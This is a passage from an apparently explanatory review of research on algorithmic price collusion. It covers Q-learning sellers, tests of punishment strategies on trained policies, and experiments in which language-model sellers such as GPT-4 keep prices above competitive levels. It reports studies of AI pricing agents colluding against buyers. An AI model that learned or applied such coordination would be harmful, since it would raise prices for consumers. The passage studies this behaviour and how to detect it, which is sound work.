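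| Round | A's price | B's price | Profits (A, B) | A's estimates (low, high) | B's estimates (low, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 3.50, 4.00 | 3.50, 4.00 |
| 1 | Low | High | 6, 1 | 4.13, 4.00 | 3.50, 3.25 |
| 2 | Low | Low | 2, 2 | 3.59, 4.00 | 3.13, 3.25 |
| 3 | High | High | 4, 4 | 3.59, 4.00 | 3.13, 3.44 |
| 4 | High | High | 4, 4 | 3.59, 4.00 | 3.13, 3.58 |

The experiment succeeds, so A switches to the low price. B earned only 1 from the high price, so it switches too. Both then earn 2, which lowers their estimates for the low price. Their estimates for the high price do not change in round 2, because neither shop charges it. Both therefore return to the high price in round 3. They value the low price at 3.59 and 3.13, although it would earn 6 against the rival's current price.

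B prices low in round 2 only because it is following its own estimates. It has no memory of A's price cut, so the low price is not a punishment, though it may look like one. In this example, the starting values make both shops return to the high price at the same time. With other values, one shop may return first, earn 1 and cut its price again, which prolongs the price war. Banchio and Mantegazza find cycles in which the sellers price high most of the time.

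They attribute the cycles to unequal speeds of learning. A seller seldom charges the price it values less, so its estimate of that price's value can stay out of date for a long time. They prove that if the algorithm revises all its estimates at the same speed, coupling disappears and the sellers learn to avoid prices that are worse whatever the rival does.

This probably also explains why constant random exploration leads to competition in *The Illusion of Collusion* but can sustain high prices here. The bandits in that paper use a plain average for each price. A rarely used price has few observations, so each new one moves its average further, and the estimates for the two prices adjust at roughly similar speeds. With a fixed learning rate, a new observation gets the same weight however rarely the price is used, so the estimate for the rarely used price lags behind.

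### Repricing at different times

The example depends on both shops changing their prices at once. After round 2, both prefer the high price. Suppose only A can reprice then. A sets the high price while B is still charging the low one, and earns 1. This lowers A's estimate for the high price from 4.00 to 3.25, below its estimate of 3.59 for the low price. B earns 6, and its estimate for the low price rises to 3.84. A returns to the low price at its next opportunity, B has no reason to leave that price, and the shops fail to coordinate.

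*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* tests this in the logit market. Each seller reprices at random moments, and the rival reprices at the same moment with probability $q$. In 100 runs per setting, sellers without memory showed hardly any collusion when $q$ was low. In a separate two-price demonstration, the sellers repriced together for 100,000 updates and then switched to independent timing. After the switch, they stopped alternating between high and low prices, their estimates fell, and they priced low most of the time. The paper shows only one representative run, but the demonstration tests the mechanism directly.

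In the same simulations, the profit index fell as exploration increased, but it rose again when exploration became very frequent, because random prices alone produce an index well above zero.

Sellers with memory also needed closely synchronised updates to keep prices high if they could observe only their rival's average price since their own last update. Those who could observe the current price kept prices high even when updates were timed independently. With ten runs per setting, the size of this difference is uncertain, but its direction makes sense because averaging makes it harder to detect the price cut that a seller would have to punish.

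Spurious collusion therefore matters more in some markets than in others. Bidders in a repeated auction act at the same time, whereas online shops may reprice whenever their stock changes. Some regulations also synchronise price changes. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously once a day, and the paper cites several studies that found higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany made petrol prices more transparent without fixing the time of changes, with better results for buyers. The two markets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

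### Genuine and spurious collusion

*Genuine or Spurious?* calls collusion genuine if sellers keep prices high because they anticipate retaliation. To distinguish genuine from spurious collusion, the paper gives sellers a one-round memory and varies their discount factor. With random exploration, impatient sellers price competitively, while sufficiently patient ones earn more than 80 per cent of the monopoly profit. With optimistic initialisation, prices are high even when the discount factor is close to zero and sellers value future profits too little for threats to matter. The paper also finds that sellers punish forced price cuts only where the theory allows it.

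This is good evidence that the exploration method matters, but weaker evidence that the patient sellers' collusion is genuine. The paper gives only one exploration schedule, in which exploration fades 100 times as fast as in the 2020 experiment, where each cell got about 20 random visits. If the sellers with memory used the faster schedule, most of their cells got no random visits. The low best-response gains in the 2020 experiment are stronger evidence of genuine collusion.

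Prices alone cannot settle the question. Chica and colleagues describe three sets of learned pricing rules that all produce the same constant high price after experimentation ends:

- Naive collusion. Each seller charges the high price whatever happened in the last round. This is an equilibrium only if the high price is already a Nash price of the one-shot game.
- Grim trigger. This is the bookshops' rule from the first section, an equilibrium if the sellers are patient enough. No seller would gain by abandoning the punishment either.
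- Increasing prices. After a deviation, the sellers drop to the Nash price and then climb back step by step.

Once the price has settled, no seller deviates, so none is punished and the market data are identical in all three cases. Chica and colleagues prove which Q-tables produce each rule, but do not show how often learning leads to the two that involve punishment. Their result for sellers whose Q-tables start at zero concerns spurious collusion. With much longer exploration, sellers have usually tried the price cut many times, so a low estimate of its value is more likely to reflect punishment.

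Some researchers want a stricter standard. In a 2024 survey, Chen Tang distinguishes spurious, genuine and authentic collusion. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, "authentic" is Tang's name for a definition by Arnoud den Boer. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) argue that Q-learning often fails to meet the conditions for autonomous collusion that would pose a cartel risk in practice. They find that it can learn collusive equilibria, but too slowly to matter for the firm's objective. They also object that the competitors are committed to using the same algorithm. Two sellers could therefore have a working punishment strategy and still fail this standard, because the strategy took too long to learn for a sensible firm to wait for it.

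Whether collusion counts as genuine or spurious also depends on which deviations a researcher tests. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* describes deterrence in its trained pairs of sellers as incomplete, because it works against a single-round price cut but not against the most profitable longer deviation. The same pair would count as genuinely colluding under the first test and spuriously colluding under the second.

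### Equilibrium without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study a no-regret learner competing with a rival that has a fixed price distribution, a pair that fits neither category. They give numerical evidence that prices in their model can reach at least $2/e$, or about 74 per cent, of the monopoly price.

A short calculation shows how a pair of sellers can get there. Suppose the cheaper seller serves the whole market, costs are zero, and the monopoly price is 1. The second seller draws its price so that the probability of exceeding $p$ is $c/p$, for prices between $c$ and 1, and charges exactly 1 with the remaining probability $c$. If the learner charges $p$, it wins with probability $c/p$ and earns

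$$p \times \frac{c}{p} = c.$$

Every price in this range is equally good for the learner, so a tiny change to the distribution is enough to make a price just below 1 the best. Once the learner settles there, the second seller undercuts it in most rounds and earns $c\ln(1/c)$ on average. The second seller's average is largest at $c = 1/e$, where each seller earns about 0.37 and buyers pay 0.74 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

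The second seller does not need to find this distribution for prices to be high. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices end up at a constant fraction of the monopoly price if the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing randomly. However, the fraction they prove is small, and the 74 per cent is a numerical result. They treat the choice of an algorithm as a commitment, where the learner enters the market first and the second seller adapts to it. If both sellers used certain common no-regret algorithms in the market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers, prices would converge to the competitive level.

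Someone on Harrington's side could reply that the second seller faces an implicit threat. While the learner charges just below 1, the second seller could earn almost 1 for a while by always charging slightly less, but it holds back because the learner would eventually cut its price too. However, if cutting a price after losing customers counts as a threat, a ban on threats would prohibit ordinary competition. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues claim only that neither algorithm explicitly encodes a threat, and they are right about that.

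### What each view implies for scoring

If the concern is harm to buyers, a benchmark should score prices against a correct Nash price and count spurious collusion the same as genuine collusion. If collusion is instead defined by the sellers' strategies, the benchmark should score whether the rival's reaction makes a price cut unprofitable. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* takes the second view and tries to remove the punishments instead of targeting high prices directly. This approach would not affect sellers who price high because they have never tried the low price.

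A third approach measures a seller's regret, using only the prices and profits the seller could observe. Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, is the extra profit a seller would have made by replacing each price it charged with the best single alternative every time it charged that price, while its rivals' prices stayed the same. Two bookshops that always price high each have a regret of 2 per day, because the low price would have earned 6 instead of 4. Their regret is the same whether they fear punishment or have never tried the low price.

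Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) explain in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that the result of such a test depends on what happened, not on what the seller intended. Their test would not flag a seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm and gets the competitive one. They argue that observable data cannot support any other kind of test.

The following table applies the three approaches to some of the sellers in this section.

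| Sellers | Price above Nash | Punishment deters a cut | High calibrated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both price high and have never tried the low price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both use a grim trigger and are patient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A learner faces a fixed price distribution | Yes | No | Yes, for the second seller |

A benchmark should report the price and the deterrence result separately, because a single collusion score would hide the difference between the first two rows. To support a claim of genuine collusion, it should also start the sellers with neutral estimates, extend the exploration phase, and repeat the runs with sellers repricing at different times. High prices that disappear under these changes were probably spurious. Under the stricter standard of den Boer and his co-authors, a benchmark would also report how long sellers take to reach high prices and how much profit they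 give up on the way.

The last row of the table shows a problem with tests that switch learning off. If a researcher freezes the learner at a price just below 1, the second seller appears to be making a large mistake, since it earns 0.37 when it could earn almost 1. With learning on, that opportunity disappears as soon as the second seller tries to exploit it. A frozen-policy test would therefore lead a researcher to diagnose spurious collusion in a market where neither seller could gain by switching to another algorithm.

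## Tests on trained policies with learning switched off

Once training ends, a researcher can switch off a seller's learning and exploration and keep only its pricing rule. In a market with two Q-learning sellers, each with 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, this frozen policy is a list of 225 prices, one for each pair the sellers could have charged in the last round. In normal play, the sellers use only a few of these entries. Any punishment must be among the others, so researchers have to force a seller to charge a price it normally wouldn't to find it.

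### The impulse-response test

Calvano and colleagues let each trained pair settle, then forced one seller to cut its price for one round to the level that earned it the most in that round. The rival followed its frozen policy throughout, and the forced seller returned to its own policy in the next round. If a pair had settled into a price cycle, Calvano and colleagues tried a cut from every point of the cycle and averaged the results.

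When both sellers had settled at 1.78, the most common shared price, and one was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own by about 13 per cent in the next round, to roughly 1.54. The seller that had cut charged about the same in that round. Both then raised their prices step by step, and the price war usually ended within five to seven rounds. On average, the cut reduced the forced seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent. Across all starting prices, the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

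Calvano and colleagues interpret this drop and return as a punishment followed by renewed cooperation. The seller forced to cut its price ends up worse off, and rivals react most harshly under the learning settings that produce the highest profits (correlation 0.76). Calvano and colleagues also point to small cuts, such as one from 1.78 to 1.74, after which both sellers dropped to about 1.55 in the next round. They argue that a system just drifting back to its resting point would not first move further away from it.

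None of the sellers trained by Calvano and colleagues learned the grim trigger, the rule of pricing low forever after a price cut. The researchers think exploration prevents it, because a random price cut would sooner or later start a price war that neither seller could end.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* audited 1,024 pairs trained in the same market and reproduced the pattern. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and both sellers returned to their earlier prices in 1,006, after 4.7 rounds on average.

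### Price wars after a price rise

A researcher can reverse the test by forcing one seller to raise its price for a round. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off aggressive price wars. In the audit, when one seller raised its price to the monopoly level, the rival's price fell from 1.78 to about 1.51. The rival's price fell in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices then recovered as they did after a forced cut.

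This is odd behaviour for a cartel. If one seller raises its price from 1.78 to 1.925 while the other keeps its price unchanged, the first loses 19 per cent of its profit for that round and its rival earns 22 per cent more, so the rival has no reason to discourage the increase. Epivent and Lambin accept that such a reaction can be part of an equilibrium, since a strategy may punish any departure from the agreed prices. They also found that sellers can settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punish departures from those. A seller that does punish departures could therefore pass or fail this test, so the test is weak evidence on its own.

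The low prices may partly be a seller's default in unfamiliar situations. Calvano and colleagues initially fill each table with the profits a seller would earn against a rival that prices at random. A row still at its starting values would produce a price of roughly 1.58, the best price against such a rival, after any surprise, upward or downward. This cannot be the whole explanation, because each cell in the 2020 experiment got about 20 random visits, so most rows had been updated. But many of those visits came early, when the rival was still pricing largely at random.

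Even a fallback like this makes a single price cut unprofitable, because the rival's price drops whatever the reason. The upward test shows that the reaction is not specific to price cuts, but it does not show that cuts would be profitable.

### The same pattern without an equilibrium

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel show that the drop and return can come from two policies that are not an equilibrium. They reduce the logit market to two prices, the Nash price ("low") and the monopoly price ("high"), and give the sellers these rules:

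| Own price and rival's price in the last round | Seller A charges | Seller B charges |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | High |
| High, low | High | Low |
| Low, high | Low | High |
| Low, low | High | High |

Both sellers normally charge the high price and each earn 0.338 per round. If a researcher forces seller A to cut its price, A earns 0.368 in that round. Both sellers then charge the low price for one round and each earn 0.223, before returning to the high price. A loses more from the cut than it gains if the discount factor is above 0.27. An observer would see a price cut, a price war, a recovery and a loss for the seller that cut, as in the 2020 experiment.

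But A never reacts when B cuts. B could earn 9 per cent more forever by charging the low price in every round, so B's rule is a mistake. In this example, forcing B to cut as well would expose the problem, and a good test should force each seller to cut in turn. The broader objection still holds, because showing that one deviation is unprofitable doesn't show that the others are.

With two prices and a one-round memory, there are only 256 pairs of rules, so the paper checks them all. It finds three kinds of equilibrium: both sellers always price low, both use the grim trigger, or both use "win-stay, lose-shift". A seller using win-stay, lose-shift charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price in the previous round, and the low price otherwise.

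In 1,000 training runs, 41 per cent of seller pairs ended with win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4 per cent with the grim trigger and 3.6 per cent with permanently low prices. The other 53 per cent did not end in an equilibrium. By the end of training, both sellers were charging the high price about 75 per cent of the time, so many of the high prices occurred without a collusive equilibrium. The result does not necessarily extend to 15 prices, where the number of possible strategy pairs has 530 digits, too many to list the equilibria.

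Den Boer and his co-authors ask for more before anyone claims that an algorithm colludes:

- Researchers should define a reward-punishment scheme precisely and count the runs that meet the definition. An average price path can hide runs that look quite different.
- They should test permanent price changes in both directions, as well as one-round cuts.
- They should show that the algorithm does well against reasonable alternatives, or explain why a firm would use it anyway.
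- The extra profit should arrive early enough to matter to the firm.

Q-learning does badly on the last two. The paper let it compete, with learning on, against the bandit algorithm Exp3. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a Q-learning seller's index, here based on discounted profits from the first round onwards, fell from 0.49 against a copy of itself to 0.26 against Exp3, while Exp3 scored 0.62. A firm whose rival uses Q-learning would therefore do better with Exp3. (The positive scores are not a sign of collusion, because random prices on this grid already score about 0.5.)

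With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after round 165 make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total, while the sellers need hundreds of thousands of rounds to converge. This timing objection is weaker for firms that reprice often. A firm that reprices every 15 minutes and faces an interest rate of 3.7 per cent a year has a discount factor of about 0.999999 per round, so the same formula gives a horizon of about 8 million rounds, which is long enough. However, in the two-price market the share of runs ending in a collusive equilibrium fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1, because the sellers no longer learned well. Patient firms would therefore have time to collude, but they probably wouldn't learn to do so with this algorithm.

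The published version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the sellers in these experiments start at the same time and share settings and price lists as well as an algorithm. It argues that this much synchronisation suggests the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to set it up.

### Does any price plan pay?

Nobody can list all the equilibria for 15 prices, but checking one trained pair is easy. The partner of a frozen seller faces a stable problem with 225 states and 15 possible prices, and dynamic programming solves this exactly. If $f(s)$ is the frozen seller's price in state $s$, the most its partner can earn from that state onwards is

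$$V(s) = \max_{p}\left[\pi(p, f(s)) + \delta\, V(p, f(s))\right].$$

One way to solve this is to start with a guess for all 225 values and apply the formula repeatedly until they stop changing. The best-response gain is the percentage by which $V$ exceeds what the partner earns with its own policy. If a reward-punishment scheme deters every deviation, the gain is zero.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* first calculated the effect of the one-round cut, which was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92 per cent). On average, the cut gained 0.035 in the round it was made and lost 0.208 afterwards, a net loss of just under 3 per cent of discounted profit. This is close to the 2020 result.

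The best possible plan, by contrast, gained 17.5 per cent on average, with a median of 16.2 per cent and a maximum of 93.7 per cent. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers had nothing to gain, and only one pair consisted of two such sellers.

These gains are surprisingly large. If a rival stayed at 1.775 whatever happened, a seller that also charged 1.775 could earn only about 10 per cent more by undercutting it. Part of the difference may come from pairs with unequal prices, in which the seller that earns less has more to gain. The rest must come from steering the rival to even higher prices.

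Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and earn 0.323 each. The rival answers any cut with a low price, which would deter a simple cut, but its table also contains an entry that keeps it at 1.85 as long as the other seller charges 1.66. A seller that knew this could exploit it by accepting a short price war to lead the rival to that entry. It would then earn 0.383 in every later round, almost a fifth more than before.

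### Why the 2020 gains were so much smaller

Calvano and colleagues reported an average gain of only 0.2 per cent. Under the audit's interpretation, their check measures only what a seller gains by picking a better price once, in a state the pair normally visits, and then returning to its own policy.

Small one-step gains can add up. If a seller could gain a share $g$ of its discounted profit in every round, the total gain would be roughly $g/(1-\delta)$, or $20g$ at $\delta = 0.95$. A one-step gain of just under 0.9 per cent per round would therefore produce the 17.5 per cent. The average loss over all states in the 2020 experiment was 1.8 per cent, which is large enough to allow such gains, so the two sets of results are compatible if the audit's reading is right.

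It is unclear whether the check by Calvano and colleagues covered only one-step deviations or longer plans too. They describe it as a comparison with best responses to the rival's policy, which would cover both. But they also say that they solved a system of linear equations, which fits a one-step check better because choosing the best price in every state makes the problem non-linear. Training many sellers with the original settings and applying the exact calculation to them would settle the question. Until someone does this, the low gains reported in 2020 are weaker evidence of genuine collusion than they first appear.

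The audit began to address this with the five pairs it trained until their policies stopped changing. These pairs also had no resets to random prices every 10,000 rounds, unlike the main population. The one-round cut was unprofitable in all five, and the average best-response gain fell to 10.4 per cent. Longer training evidently helps, but nobody knows how much of the best-response gain would remain in a large population.

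The one-round cut is also worth studying because a Q-learning seller experiments by charging a random price and then usually returning to its policy. It therefore mostly tries isolated deviations, and if these lose money, it has little reason to leave the high price. The audit reasonably concludes that collusion survives because the sellers never try the profitable deviations, but they did try simpler ones during training, and the frozen policies make those unprofitable. This deterrence can keep two learners at a high price, though it would not stop a rival with a better algorithm from deviating.

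### Comparison with random and hand-built policies

Two frozen policies map each pair of prices to exactly one next pair. Since there are only 225 pairs, prices must eventually repeat, even if the policies make no sense. It is more informative to check whether prices return to where they were before the test.

In the 2020 experiment, 92 per cent of runs returned to their usual prices from every possible starting state, which Calvano and colleagues saw as an ability to restart cooperation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* found almost the same pattern, with all 225 states leading to the same final price pair or cycle (a single attractor) in 89 per cent of pairs of trained policies. But it concluded that the return is not a response to the price cut, because these policies would return to the same prices after any disturbance.

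To see how much of this comes from training, the audit filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and ran the same test on each pair from five starting states.

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors per pair, on average | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| States that lead to the main attractor | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials that returned to the earlier prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Rounds needed to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
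| Returns that ended above 0.3 on the price index | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Random policies have no strategy, yet they still returned to their earlier prices in 70 per cent of trials, so a return is poor evidence of punishment. Sellers that do punish might not return at all, since two grim-trigger sellers would stay at the low price.

The depth of the drop is more informative. A random policy's next price averages 1.70, the midpoint of the grid, whereas the trained rivals dropped to about 1.54 in the 2020 experiment and about 1.47 in the audit, so these sellers did learn in training to charge low prices after a disturbance. The overshooting that impressed Calvano and colleagues is weaker evidence. Because 8 of the 15 grid prices are below 1.74, a random policy would overshoot a cut from 1.78 to 1.74 more than half the time.

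The audit also measured how each seller's price depends on its rival's last price when its own last price was the usual one. The most profitable single-round reply rises steadily with the rival's price. The learned replies followed this pattern only loosely; their rank correlation averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. A low correlation cannot show that punishment is missing, although the audit takes it as a sign that nothing in the policy could act as a threat. A perfect grim-trigger seller, which charges 1.78 after 1.78 and the Nash price after anything else, would score only 0.12.

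A table with one round of memory is large enough to hold a punishment strategy, as the audit confirmed with two strategies written by hand. The first charges the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and a high price otherwise. The second does the same, but once it has charged the Nash price it keeps doing so, because its own last price serves as a record that the rival has undercut. Against a rival that undercut for five rounds and then returned to its earlier price, the first strategy punished for five rounds and the second punished forever. The test does not show whether a learner could find these rules by trial and error, and Calvano and colleagues' point about exploration suggests that the second would not last through training.

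### Opponents that follow a script

Researchers write the rule that a scripted opponent follows, so they know whether the opponent punishes. A trained seller that takes punishment into account should keep its price high against a grim-trigger opponent and behave differently against one that never reacts.

If a match begins at random prices, a grim-trigger opponent is likely to treat the first price as a cut and switch to the Nash price at once, so it looks exactly like an opponent that always charges the Nash price. The audit therefore started each match with both sellers at the cooperative price and ran it for 50 rounds. Within four rounds, 1,577 of the 2,048 trained sellers (77 per cent) undercut the grim-trigger opponent. This set off the permanent price war, and the sellers never went back to cooperating. In the small population trained to the original stopping rule, four of five sellers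 did the same.

In a wider set of matches against nine scripted opponents, the average price index was 0.155, compared with 0.67 when the same sellers played their own partners. The index ranged from 0.12 against an opponent that always charged the Nash price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. No opponent restored the high prices, whether it punished or cooperated.

This shows that the sellers did not learn a general lesson about punishment, but it is weaker evidence about how they behave with their own partners. A seller that learned to hold 1.78 would not necessarily hold another cooperative price, and it cannot adjust with learning off. It also did not train with the scripted opponent, so the test partly measures the effect of a new partner.

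### New partners

Rematching, which pairs sellers from different training runs, tests that effect directly. A seller with a complete collusive strategy of its own should be able to use it with sellers it did not train with.

Calvano and colleagues paired their sellers with new rivals, with exploration off but learning on. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, and they describe coordination as "almost completely pair-specific". The new pairs then recovered to somewhat below the original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. They reached the original level when they were allowed to explore again. The recovery still took tens of thousands of rounds, and 10,000 rounds take three and a half months at one round every 15 minutes. Firms would lose most of the collusive profit during that time.

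Prices do not recover when learning is switched off. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* measured the long-run price from each of the 225 starting states in 2,000 random rematches, and the average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. In 7.4 per cent of the rematches, prices ended below the Nash price. The two studies' results are closer than they look, because a price index of 0.134 corresponds to a profit index of about 0.22.

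The index could also collapse between sellers that punish deviations. If one has learned to defend a price of 1.74 and the other 1.82, each will treat the other's normal price as a deviation. The audit checked this by rematching sellers from pairs that had settled at the same price, and the index still fell to 0.138. Two sellers that had both learned to hold the same constant price would keep it if they started there, but the rematched sellers have no common way of returning to it from other prices. The result therefore depends on averaging over all starting states. If both firms started at the same high price, a test with learning switched off might make them look much more collusive.

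Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, attribute the collapse to overfitting, meaning that a program has adapted so closely to its training conditions that it fails elsewhere. They separate a training context from a testing context. The two may differ only in the random seed, in which case the seller faces an unfamiliar rival in an identical market, or they may also differ in market parameters. With 20 prices instead of 15, collusion consistently broke down in testing. Prices tended towards the one-shot Nash level, especially when the two contexts were nearly identical. More rounds with frozen policies did not restore collusion. Renewed learning did, but it took so many rounds that they doubt it would be practical for a firm in a real market.

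Eschenbaum and colleagues then let each seller see only its own last price, not its rival's. With this restriction, collusion survived the move to a new context for some market parameters. They think the restriction forces sellers to learn simpler patterns that also work with rivals they did not train with. They conclude that competition authorities should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms, even if each firm trains its own. The finding may not be general, since Deng and colleagues saw prices near the Nash level when their sellers had only this information.

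A forced price cut can look unprofitable even when the rival cannot see the cut and so cannot punish it. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, offers an explanation: sellers can learn to punish themselves. After cutting its price, the seller keeps its own price low for a while, and this causes the loss. A loss after a forced cut is therefore not enough to show that the rival punished it, and a researcher should check which seller caused the loss. The best-response calculation would expose self-punishment, because the rival's price does not depend on the cut and the seller could keep charging the most profitable price.

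### Deep learners and language models

The exact methods work because a table with 15 prices and one round of memory has just 225 states. Sellers with continuous prices or long memories have too many states to list. According to the audit, upward shocks, scripted opponents and rematching also apply to deep learners, but its argument that prices must repeat does not. The following table extends this to language models.

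| Test | Deep learners | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Forced cut or rise | Works; repeat it if the policy picks prices at random | Works; replace one price and repeat many times |
| Scripted opponents | Works | Works |
| Rematching | Works | Swap price histories between runs, as there is no training partner |
| Best-response gain | Train a new seller against the frozen one | Try a fixed list of longer deviations |
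| Random-policy comparison | Use untrained networks and a sample of starting prices | No close equivalent |
| Hand-built punisher | Use it to check that the test detects punishment | Instruct a model to punish, for the same purpose |

Training a new seller against a frozen one gives only a lower bound on the best-response gain. The frozen seller is exploitable if the new one finds a profitable strategy, but a failure to find one may mean only that the new seller's training failed. Deng and colleagues in effect ran this test when they trained new deep learners against frozen tabular sellers, and the deep learners exploited them substantially.

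Learning can't be switched off entirely in a language model, because even though the model itself stays the same, its behaviour can change as the price history in its prompt grows. Comparing behaviour before and after a forced price cut would therefore mix up the effect of the cut with changes that would have happened anyway. The researcher should instead copy the history at a chosen round, continue one copy normally and the other with the forced cut, and compare the two over many repetitions.

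## Experiments and packaged tests with language models

Unlike a Q-learning seller, a language model is already trained when the experiment starts. Experiments with language-model sellers last a few hundred rounds at most, and several have ended with prices well above the Nash price. But their results are harder to interpret because prices can depend on the wording of the instructions, the currency and how the seller is shown past prices.

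### How a language model becomes a seller

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in the two-seller logit market of Calvano and colleagues. They have revised the paper since, most recently in August 2026. In every round, each seller's model receives a text with the following parts:

- an instruction to maximise the user's profit in the long run
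- the cost per unit and a price that no customer would exceed, which discourages absurdly high prices
- both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, with the seller's own sales and profits
- two files of notes, one for plans and one for insights, which the model wrote in the previous round

The model replies with its observations, new versions of both files and a price. It keeps nothing else between rounds and is not trained further while in the market, so everything it learns about buyers or its rival has to be in the price history or the notes. The instructions do not describe demand or mention that the rival is a program. The sellers cannot exchange messages.

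The notes affect pricing. When Fish and colleagues tested a seller without a rival, it settled at the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased both note files after every round.

They also chose a model by testing five in the market without a rival. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, which it did in all three of its runs. Claude 2.1 refused to set prices in two of its three runs. This screening matters because a model that cannot find the best price alone may charge too much in a two-seller market simply because it is bad at pricing.

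### Two wordings of one instruction

In the main experiment, Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that differ by a few lines. In one, they repeated that the seller should avoid actions that "undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times for 300 rounds and averaged prices over the last 50 rounds. A 300-round run takes about three days at one round every 15 minutes.

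Prices ended above the Nash level with both wordings. They were much higher with the profit wording, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' profits were close to the monopoly level. With the undercutting wording, the average price was about halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices.

The model seems to have the same knowledge under both versions. Asked whether a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more, GPT-4 answered yes 20 times out of 20 with either wording. The extra sentence must therefore change what the model focuses on. Wording also mattered in a repeated auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bidders reminded that low bids mean higher profits kept 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6 per cent for those reminded that high bids win more often.

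The next table converts the averages that Fish and colleagues report for three other comparisons into the two indices.

| Model and instructions | Runs | Average price | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, undercutting wording | 21 | 1.689 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, the same, but earlier profit is better | 12 | 1.685 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit wording | 21 | 1.79 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

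The last row is from February 2026, when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a model two years newer. It also set high prices, so the 2024 result was not specific to GPT-4. But if two sellers both charged the average price of 1.79, their profit index would be almost 0.9, about twice the reported figure. Some sellers must have charged very different prices from their rivals, or priced so far above the monopoly level that their profit fell. Few individual runs, therefore, probably resemble the average.

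The middle row resembles the control condition in which Q-learning sellers ignore the future, but the model was told only that earlier profit is preferable to later profit. A seller with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit and is still patient enough to collude. So although prices hardly changed, concern about future retaliation could still have been keeping them high. A proper control would tell the model that future profits do not count at all.

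### What the sellers write about price wars

Fish and colleagues searched the written plans of GPT-4 sellers for signs of concern about retaliation. Of the 88,419 sentences in these plans, 239 mentioned a price war. In 221 of those, the language was closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and 60 per cent of the 221 came from sellers prompted with the profit wording.

To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to rounds 2 to 13 of each run, replaced a seller's plans with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and asked for a new price. They call this implantation. The new prices averaged 0.039 higher than the originals. Implanting sentences about undercutting instead lowered prices by 0.038. Erasing the insights cannot explain both results, so the model does act on the content of its plans. The difference in price between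 the two kinds of sentence is about 17 per cent of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

This is good evidence that a written plan can change a price. It is much weaker evidence that fear of price wars kept prices high in the original runs, where fewer than 3 sentences in 1,000 mentioned one. Fish and colleagues reply that the implanted warning had less effect on sellers with the profit wording (0.020, compared with 0.058), as would be expected if those sellers were already avoiding price wars without writing about it. But those sellers' prices were also higher to begin with, which may have left less room for an increase. The reported p-values are also probably too small, because the 3,024 implanted prices come from only 42 runs.

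The other evidence is a regression of each seller's price on its own and its rival's price in the previous round. The coefficient on the rival's price is 0.103 with the profit wording and 0.022 with the undercutting wording. Fish and colleagues interpret these positive coefficients as consistent with reward and punishment. But a seller who cares only about current profit also lowers its price when its rival does, by roughly 0.4 for each unit of the rival's cut in this market. Even if the rival's cut were permanent, the coefficients for the profit wording imply a total response of only $0.103/(1-0.484) = 0.20$, where 0.484 is the coefficient on the seller's own last price. GPT-4 therefore reacted less to its rival's price than a seller would under ordinary competition.

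In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) demonstrate the problem by telling a language model that only the current round's profit counted. This removed any reason to punish, but they still found a coefficient of 0.21, twice GPT-4's.

### Forcing a seller to cut its price

Tran and Yu tested for punishment by forcing one seller to cut its price by 10 per cent for one round in one of two copies of a running market. If the seller cuts by 0.18 and its rival then lowers its own price by 0.18, the response is 1. They count a response as punishment only if the cut is unprofitable and the response is larger than that of a seller who maximises current profit.

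The test can detect punishment. When Tran and Yu told Qwen3-8B (a small model that anyone can download) to punish, its response to the most profitable one-round cut was 1.72, and the cut lost money. The following results are for models that were not told to punish, run with the prompts and note files of Fish and colleagues. The gpt-oss models are open models from OpenAI.

| Model and instructions | Price index | Response to a 10% cut | Response if only current profit mattered |
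|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, profit wording | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| gpt-oss-20b, undercutting wording | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| gpt-oss-120b, profit wording | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
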